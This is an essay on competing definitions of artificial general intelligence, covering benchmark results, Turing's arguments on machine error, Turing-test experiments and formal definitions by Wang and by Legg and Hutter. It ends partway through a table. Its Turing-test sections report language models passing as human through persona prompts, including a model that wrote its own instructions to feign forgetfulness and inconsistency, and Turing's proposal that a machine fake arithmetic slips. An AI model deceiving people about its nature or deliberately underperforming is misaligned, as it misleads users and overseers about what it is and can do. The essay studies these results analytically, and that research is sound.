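# Defining artificial general intelligence: human-level performance, learning speed and the place of error

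## Three standards for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system with broad abilities rather than skill at one kind of task. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Researchers agree on about that much, but they disagree about how broad the abilities must be, whether people are the right comparison, and whether it matters how a system acquired its skills. Most definitions use one of three standards. Under the human-level performance standard, a system counts as AGI if it does a wide range of tasks as well as people do. Under the skill-acquisition efficiency standard, a system is judged by how much skill it gains at unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. The reliability standard requires a generally intelligent system to make no errors, or at least no elementary or inconsistent ones.

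### One system, three verdicts

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026, is a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Testers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of them correctly, more than any other model at the time. A lawyer might do better on the legal questions, but it is hard to imagine one person doing better on all 42 topics. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that the model also set records in OpenAI's own tests of command-line work, operating computer programs and customer service.

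ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, made by hand so that no player would have seen them before. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules by trying things. At least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

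GPT-5.5 also often answered when it should have declined. A hallucination is a fluent, confident and false statement that a language model produces, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gave the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only from the questions a model failed to get right, as the share it answered wrongly rather than answering in part or admitting ignorance. GPT-5.5 failed to get 43% of the questions right, so its wrong answers made up about 37% of the whole test. The benchmark's overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so GPT-5.5 scored 57 minus 37, or 20. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered only about 46% of the questions correctly,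 but only about 20% wrongly.

GPT-5.5 has a decent claim to general intelligence by the standard of human-level performance, at least for knowledge and for work done at a computer. It plainly fails on skill-acquisition efficiency, because it could not solve the games, which untrained people can solve. It also fails on reliability, because more than a third of its answers to hard factual questions were wrong.

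Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a more formal version of this exercise, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on learning efficiency or those that compare a system's whole profile of abilities with a person's. Definitions based on economic effect could not settle it without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the disagreement than as a measurement of it. The paper still seems right that the rival definitions measure different quantities and that more test results will not make them converge.

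The scores soon went out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* list 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and by mid-November the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%. The set-up matters, though, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Falsehoods have also become rarer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder revision of the factual test from October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. It also scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3, so one model can now do well on both tests. People still argue about whether such a model is AGI because they disagree about what the tests would have to show.

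### What each standard rewards

Google DeepMind's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is typical of the human-level performance standard. Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote it in *Pathways to AGI* and point out that it doesn't specify which humans. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, or the average across all people, and these standards are very different. A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. Such definitions don't consider how a system achieves its results. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that her team deliberately focused on what a system can do rather than how it does it.

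Advocates of skill-acquisition efficiency consider that indifference a mistake. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. As Fletcher and Khan summarize his complaint, developers can improve performance on a known task with enough data, yet learn little about how the system would do on an unknown one. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness made a similar point in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn and reason much better.

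This standard uses the terms prior, meaning knowledge or an assumption that a learner has before it meets a task, and generalization, meaning the application of what it learned from past cases to new ones. In recordings of the ARC games, GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the old arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It was relying on a wrong prior from its training text. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 moves, despite a false idea of what a click did. The same idea failed on the next level, and the model never recovered, because it could not generalize from the one case it had solved. This is also why ARC Prize measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs compared with the number people need. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the number of moves shows how much experience of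 a game the player required, which a record of wins alone would not show.

The literature on the reliability standard is less tidy, and its bluntest statement appears in an opinion piece in Entrepreneur. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* credits Augmented Mind and Manolo Remiddi with the line, "AGI is the point where you can trust the output without checking." It also cites Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who calls current systems "jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

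Few researchers want a machine that never errs, although trust without checking, taken literally, sounds like a demand for one. No person would pass such a test, though a pocket calculator nearly would within its narrow range. Researchers who cite errors against a system usually object to the kind of error, such as a false statement made with full confidence, a slip that a child would avoid, or a right answer that turns wrong when someone rewords the question. The scoring of AA-Omniscience fits this milder demand, since a model loses no points for admitting that it does not know. Pointing out that everyone makes mistakes easily refutes the strict demand but not the milder one.

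### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies could upset the military balance. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud noted that human workers get tired, slack off, go home and make mistakes. In this view, a machine with the same intelligence would not tire, slack off or go home, so merely matching human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. Gubrud also expected that real systems would be only roughly human-like and would pass human equivalence without stopping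 there.

The paper had little to do with the term's spread. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" was too controversial. "Strong AI" was in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. The word "general" also pointed to the g factor, the single underlying ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the research field from Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

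Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, as IBM's Deep Blue did, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She notes that some of the supposedly narrow work later helped the field advance.

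### Definitions by paid work

A standard of human-level performance requires a choice of tasks. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed using the jobs that people ordinarily do. He meant this employment test to replace Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the proposal at length. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson's sample, taken from a public list of vacancies, included roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, tour guide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too hard, and replied that "humans do all of those things."

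*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nilsson later asked only for the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not any employer did so, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI favoured the test and suggested a vocational exam for each occupation. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster. This argument uses learning speed to defend a definition based on performance.

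OpenAI's 2018 Charter has the best-known definition of this family, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It differs from Nilsson's in requiring machines to outperform people rather than do the job acceptably, but only at most economically valuable work. Neither definition requires freedom from error, because employers do not require it either and will keep a paralegal who makes occasional mistakes.

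Money can also distort the definition. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a poor measure of intelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power.

### Two objections to measuring by people

Nilsson, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ARC Prize all measure intelligence against human ability, speed or error. ARC Prize, for example, compares a model's moves with people's. Critics object to this human yardstick in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

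One objection is that forgetting, tiredness and slips in arithmetic are human limits, not part of intelligence, and should not be built into its definition. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and he and other early AGI researchers fully expected machines to surpass it. On this view, a definition should not require a machine to match people, and it is even worse for one to excuse a machine's mistakes because people make them too.

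The usual reply is that some mistakes are unavoidable in learning, because a learner that generalizes has to draw conclusions about cases it has not seen, and some of those conclusions will be wrong. Mistakes caused by tiredness are clearly not of this kind. It is much less clear whether hallucinations are, or whether they are just a defect that better engineering would remove, and much of the dispute about error concerns this question.

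The other objection is that people are the wrong measure of generality because they are not general themselves. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and are poor long-term planners for related reasons. MIRI, though friendly to the idea of AGI, made a similar observation that individuals are terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at a few. No one person does all the jobs on Nilsson's list, so a machine that passed his test would match a whole workforce rather than a person.

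These objections support each other less than critics sometimes assume. Calling the human level an arbitrary point presupposes a scale of general intelligence with people somewhere on it, and Gopnik denies that such a scale exists. Goertzel takes a position in between. He grants that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", since every real system solves some kinds of problem better than others, but he holds that some systems are more general than others. If he is right, the limits of human generality are no reason to give up the term, but they are a reason to doubt that it should mean matching people.

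## Turing on fallible machines, and the first objections to imitating people (1947 to the 1990s)

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, was the first to argue at any length that a thinking machine should be free to make mistakes. On 20 February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. For ordinary calculation, he wanted proved limits on the size of the machine's errors, because a machine cannot use common sense to judge how accurate an answer is, as a person doing sums by hand can. He also wanted programmers to build in frequent checks, so that the machine would stop when one failed and display which one it was.

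Turing was more willing to credit a machine with intelligence if it could modify its own starting instructions. After a while these might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be getting the results its builders wanted, only more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master but had added much more by his own work, and thought one would then have to call the machine intelligent. Beating an average chess player by rule of thumb did not impress him. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he told the audience.

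### The argument of 1947

Turing expected people to object that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms. To those who meant only that machines are rigid, he answered that earlier machines had too little storage to leave room for discretion. A harder version of the objection came from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into those the system can prove and those it cannot.

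Turing had helped to prove this himself. In a simplified version of the reasoning, a machine M is built to answer whether a given machine, on receiving a description of itself, will ever print "yes". A second machine, D, passes any description it receives to M and then prints the opposite of M's answer. Suppose M is asked about D. If M answers "yes", D prints "no", so M is wrong. If M answers "no", D prints "yes", so M is wrong again. If M never answers, D never prints anything, so the right answer was "no" and M failed to give it. Improving M does not help, because one can build a new D for the improved machine. Formulae in a rich enough logical system can express questions of this kind, so a machine that sorted them all perfectly would be an M that never fails, which cannot exist.

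The objector then says that a mathematician faced with a difficult formula looks for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision, whereas the machine must sometimes fail to reach one.

Turing replied that the machine should be given "fair play". Its designers could arrange for it to give occasional wrong answers instead of sometimes giving none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, but we tend to excuse those blunders and give the person another chance, while "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several theorems came close to showing this, but they had no bearing on how much intelligence a machine might display if it did not claim to be infallible.

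### May err, or must err?

According to Turing's own 1950 summary of the mathematical result, there will be some questions to which the machine gives either a wrong answer or no answer, however long one waits. A machine can therefore avoid every wrong answer by sometimes giving none, so the result does not prove that an intelligent machine must make mistakes. For example, a machine could work through all possible proofs in order and announce "provable" whenever it finds a proof of the formula in question. It would never be wrong, but it would run for ever on a formula that has no proof.

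So a machine that must answer every question will answer some wrongly. "Infallible" in Turing's sentence must therefore mean both never wrong and always able to answer. The milder form of the reliability standard requires less, because it lets a system say that it does not know. Every theorem Turing had in mind allows for a machine that answers only some questions and gets those right.

The theorem also concerns an infinite set of questions. For any finite list, some machine can answer every question correctly, because someone could store the answers in it. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a system gives the wrong date for a treaty or makes an arithmetic mistake. Attempts to prove formally that language models cannot avoid error came only in the 2020s.

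The step from saying that an intelligent machine may make mistakes to saying that it must rests on Turing's remark about how mathematicians work. People who try new methods blunder, and a machine that tried new methods would presumably blunder too. This is a plausible observation about discovery, but he offered no proof of it. He also said only that "we could arrange" for wrong answers, not that they were necessary. Turing makes a good case in the lecture that a machine can make mistakes and still be intelligent, but he does not show that it must make them.

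The objection has a gap too, because it assumes that human mathematicians can eventually settle any formula. In 1950 Turing pointed out that people had asserted this without proof. He granted that catching a machine in a wrong answer makes us feel superior, but thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it. He added that the victory is over only one machine, and another might answer the same question correctly.

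Turing's plea for fair play also covered training. A mathematician has had years of it, which he compared to putting instruction tables into a machine, so he thought nobody should expect a machine to develop far on its own. It needed contact with human beings "in order that it may adapt itself to their standards". This is an early form of measuring machines against people. One can agree that a learning machine deserves some patience and still doubt that it should learn human standards.

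### The imitation game and the wrong sum

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the interrogator would go wrong as often as when a man played it. Later in the paper the machine plays against a man, and the usual modern version sets a machine against a person.

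Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, though people sometimes take it for the pass mark. Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* adds that Turing always wrote of a "game", and that commentators who renamed it the "Turing test" brought it closer to a definition of intelligence than he had intended.

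Turing gave a few sample questions to show the range of the game. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it "never could write poetry". When asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621.

The correct total is 105721. In the tens column, 5 and 6 plus the 1 carried from the units make 12, which carries 1 to the hundreds. There, 9 and 7 plus the carried 1 make 17, so the hundreds digit should be 7. The witness's answer has a 6, as it would if the witness had forgotten the carried 1, and every other digit is right. Turing did not comment on the mistake where it occurs. It could be his own slip or the printer's, but a dropped carry is the kind of error people make, and a later passage suggests that he planned it.

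Turing first responded to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes by asking, "Are they any the worse for that?" He then supposed the critics meant that an interrogator in the imitation game could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems and noticing its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

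One objection is that a machine that can add quickly and perfectly does better at the game by adding slowly and badly. The 30-second pause and the wrong digit are both disguises. They have nothing to do with thinking, and an engineer who wanted a useful machine would remove them.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing thought that the complaint also confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually discuss idealized machines that have no such faults, and in that sense it is true that machines never make mistakes. An error of conclusion is possible only when the output has some meaning. A machine makes one when it types a false equation, such as "0 = 1", or a false English sentence, even if every part works as it should.

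Turing's more interesting example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. He wrote that we must expect such a method to give wrong results occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper he gave the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children generalize sensibly, but from too little experience.

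By Turing's definition, the faked sum is also an error of conclusion, because the machine types something false while working exactly as designed. But the machine that fakes a slip has the right answer available, so its mistake has nothing to do with learning, unlike the mistake of a machine that generalizes too far. People who say that mistakes are part of human-like knowledge therefore need examples like the English children, not the sum in the imitation game.

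In the last part of the 1950 paper, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of writing an adult mind directly. He expected a machine prepared this way to need no special coaching in human fallibility. The printed text says that fallibility is likely to be "omitted" in a natural way, but he seems to have meant the opposite, that a taught machine would make mistakes on its own. He wrote that learnt processes do not give complete certainty of result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt."

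This argument again supports "may" better than "must". A learner is less than completely certain of anything it can unlearn. But an uncertain belief can still be true, and a careful or lucky learner might hold many revisable beliefs, none of them false. Mistakes are unavoidable only if the learner faces cases that its experience does not settle and commits itself to an answer anyway, as the English children did.

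### French's seagulls and other objections to imitation

Turing himself raised the most important objection to his game. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, even though he can think. Machines, likewise, might do something that counts as thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that nobody need be troubled by it if some machine could play the game well. His reply makes success in the game sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so the game gives no guidance about the many possible minds that would fail it.

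The psychologist Robert French argued this with a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). On a Nordic island, the only flying things anyone knows of are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to count a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles and albatrosses all fail. The philosophers' test detects only flight like a Nordic seagull's, and French thought that Turing's test similarly detects only intelligence like a human's.

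French accepted that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he denied that anything could pass without having lived a human life. He argued that an interrogator could ask what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up from experience. For example, people recognize "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such delays in a group of people beforehand, give both contestants the same task, and identify as human the one whose times were closer to the group's average. If that seems unfair, the interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear. Most people find the first name dreadful and the second rather sweet, because they half-notice echoes of "ugly", "snugly"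 and "cuddly". No dictionary lists these words, and nobody could program all the relevant associations one by one.

The philosophical part of French's argument has lasted better than the prediction. By 2001 Peter Turney had claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers to French's questions by counting which words occur together in 350 million web pages. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French replied that the program failed even on simple examples and that a clever interrogator would expose it anyway. Turney's program was crude, but language models now do roughly what it attempted, learning human associations from text without living a human life.

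French also noted that the test is pass-or-fail, although intelligence in animals and children clearly comes in degrees. He suggested that it might be better to discuss general intelligence in terms of the ability to form categories, learn new concepts and adapt old ones to a new environment. He did not say how to measure these abilities, but his suggestion is close to the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency.

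Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, went further than French. They argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI, that loyalty to Turing's 1950 vision had become "actively harmful to our field", and that the cognitive science he had tried to create must reject his research goal. Their objection is to a research programme, so someone can think the game is good philosophy and still agree that engineers should not try to build machines that win it.

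The Loebner contest, an annual competition for conversation programs that began in 1991, gave some support to this worry. It had a nominal first prize of $1,500, and its sponsor reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. According to Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, each judge at the first contest ranked the computer terminals from least to most human-like and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began. By the usual account, entrants gained by faking typing errors, which critics called "artificial stupidity". This is plausible because a program could move up the ranking by mistyping a word, without understanding anything better.

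### Language models that pass

No program passed a serious version of the test for decades. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first tried a simplified version in which the interrogator talks to one witness for five minutes and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they found that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

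Jones and Bergen (2026) restored Turing's three players in their next experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Random guessing would pick the machine as the person half the time. Some of the language models received only a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave some background information. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

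Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt 56% of the time. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 got 36% and LLaMa got 38%. ELIZA got 23%. Because five minutes is short, the researchers ran a third study with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, which interrogators chose in 59% of games. They chose LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

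Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the three-player game in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it had seen much less Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. The resulting prompt told the model to seem like an ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one, and allowed it to forget details, change its view slightly and be inconsistent. It also advised against understanding everything too quickly. Turing had likewise suggested deliberate mistakes, but here the model wrote the instruction itself. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. These results give no sign that the judges could tell the model from the person, though the sample is too small to exclude judges who are right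 about two times in three.

Results vary with the format. *Who are you?* describes a far larger two-player game, with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which people identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a group version with 17 people and 19 language models, in which people still sometimes mistook the models for humans. Speech seems harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 73% of spoken dialogues.

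### What seeming human is evidence of

These results show that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation, and they weaken French's prediction. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in the three-player study. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains many descriptions of such experiences. French might answer that none of these interrogators polled a sample of people beforehand, as his method requires. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a language model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Having lived a human life may still make a difference there, but ordinary conversation evidently does not require it.

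The game does much worse as a measure of intelligence, and the persona prompt is the best evidence for that. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the prompt, yet its success rate doubled when it was told to act like a shy young person. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that a model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it admits to being an AI. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it doesn't show that the 73% measures how intelligent GPT-4.5 is, and they suggest reading the game as a test of humanlikeness instead. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined, while 61% included small talk.

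They insist that simple tricks cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. The Finnish games give some reason to doubt this. Judges there took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and they were right in 2 and wrong in 15, because the model wrote convincing slang that they did not expect from a machine. A trick can beat a real person if it exploits judges' false beliefs about what machines can do.

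In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. But the experiment did not separate the effect of mistakes from that of slang, tone and personality, and one of its findings counts against his explanation. Interrogators who chose a witness because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate, so ignorance was still a fairly good sign of a real person.

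By the reliability standard, all this counts against a machine that wins the imitation game. A system that never made arithmetic mistakes and always knew the limits of its knowledge would have to hide both qualities to win, just as the witness in Turing's example may have hidden its skill at arithmetic.

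## Two definitions that do not refer to people: Wang and Legg and Hutter (1995 to 2019)

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, proposed a definition of intelligence that does not mention people in 1995 and defended it at length in 2019. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", published a quite different one with Marcus Hutter in 2007. Both definitions concern how well a system copes with situations it has not met before. Neither requires it to do human jobs or resemble a person, so a machine has no reason to hide its skill at arithmetic. The definitions differ over mistakes. Wang thinks an intelligent system can never be free of them, whereas the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory predicts more accurately as its evidence grows.

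### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." The idea began as a contrast with ordinary computing, where a program follows a fixed procedure that its author knows to be correct. Wang points out that this approach fails if nobody can state the problem as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, if the system has no procedure for it, or if the procedure needs more time or memory than the system has. People constantly face such problems and manage, and Wang thinks this is what intelligence is.

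A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to carry out that procedure. An intelligent system normally lacks one or both. It is finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant however much work arrives. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that people may tell it or ask it anything it can take in, including things that contradict its beliefs.

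These conditions lead to mistakes. A system short of memory forgets facts that would have corrected it. A system short of time has to skip possibilities it knows are relevant, and the best answer may be among them. An open system has to predict a future that may not resemble its past, so earlier success does not guarantee that its next prediction will be right.

Like Turing's remarks on learning machines, this argument shows that such a system may make mistakes, not strictly that it must. It goes further than Turing's in one respect. His theorem left open the possibility that a machine could avoid error by giving no answer, but under a time limit that is not always harmless. A driver who cannot tell whether the road ahead is clear still has to brake or carry on, and either could be wrong.

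Wang still holds that some answers are better than others, and he uses the term relative rationality for doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow. Adaptation here means trying to learn from experience, so a farmer who plants by the pattern of the last ten years has adapted even if a freak frost then kills the crop. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a conventional program. A fixed ability may well work better than intelligence in a stable environment, and neither is any use in complete chaos.

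Relative rationality excuses only the mistakes that a system could not have avoided with the knowledge and resources it had, so each mistake has to be judged separately. If a system knows how to carry digits and has time to check its sum, a shortage of knowledge or time does not explain a dropped carry.

### Nine flying birds and a penguin

Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) around the definition. "Non-axiomatic" means that experience can revise any belief the system holds about the world. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief:

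frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, w is the total amount of evidence, positive and negative, and k is a positive constant, usually 1. With k = 1, confidence is 0 before any evidence arrives and 1/2 after one observation. With more evidence it approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Suppose the system has seen nine birds, and all nine flew. For the belief that birds fly, w⁺ and w are both 9, so the frequency is 9/9 = 1 and the confidence is 9/10 = 0.9. The system predicts that the next bird will fly, but the next bird is a penguin, which does not. w⁺ stays at 9 and w rises to 10, so the frequency falls to 9/10 = 0.9 and the confidence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

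The system was wrong about the penguin, but its prediction was the best one available. A system that predicted a flightless bird would have gone against all nine observations. One that had put the frequency at 0.9 beforehand would have been right, but with no evidence for choosing 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.5.

In NARS, confidence rises even after a mistake because it measures how firmly the evidence fixes the frequency, not the chance that the belief is true. After nine birds, one more observation could leave the frequency anywhere from 9/10 to 10/10, a range of 0.1. After ten birds, it could leave the frequency anywhere from 9/11 to 10/11, a range of about 0.09. With k = 1, the range always equals 1 minus the confidence.

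Revision adds the new evidence to the old. In ordinary logic, a single flightless penguin refutes the statement that all birds fly, but here the belief is only weakened, which is sensible because most birds do fly. The system also forms a new belief, that penguins fly, with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 1/2. A second flightless penguin would raise that confidence to 2/3 and give the system better grounds for treating penguins as an exception.

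Using two numbers also distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the belief that it lands heads has a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.999. If nobody has tossed the coin, the confidence is 0. A system that makes this distinction can report when it does not know, as the milder form of the reliability standard requires. But high confidence does not ensure good calibration, meaning that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. After seeing 99 flying birds in one forest, a system would have a confidence of 0.99 that birds fly, and would still predict badly among the penguins of Antarctica.

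Wang reports that NARS reproduces several biases and fallacies that psychologists have found in people. He argues that psychologists wrongly classed some of these as errors because they judged people by classical logic and probability theory, which ignore limits on knowledge and time. But he sees no reason why a machine should behave like a person, because he expects its behaviour to depend on its own experience, which will differ from ours.

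### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this mathematically. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

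The measure adds up the agent's success over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
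- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ), so simple environments count most. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers but continues with 58, which nobody would call the intelligent answer.

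For a toy calculation, suppose that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Real programs are far longer.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one button that pays | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Press two buttons in turn | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Play a board game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

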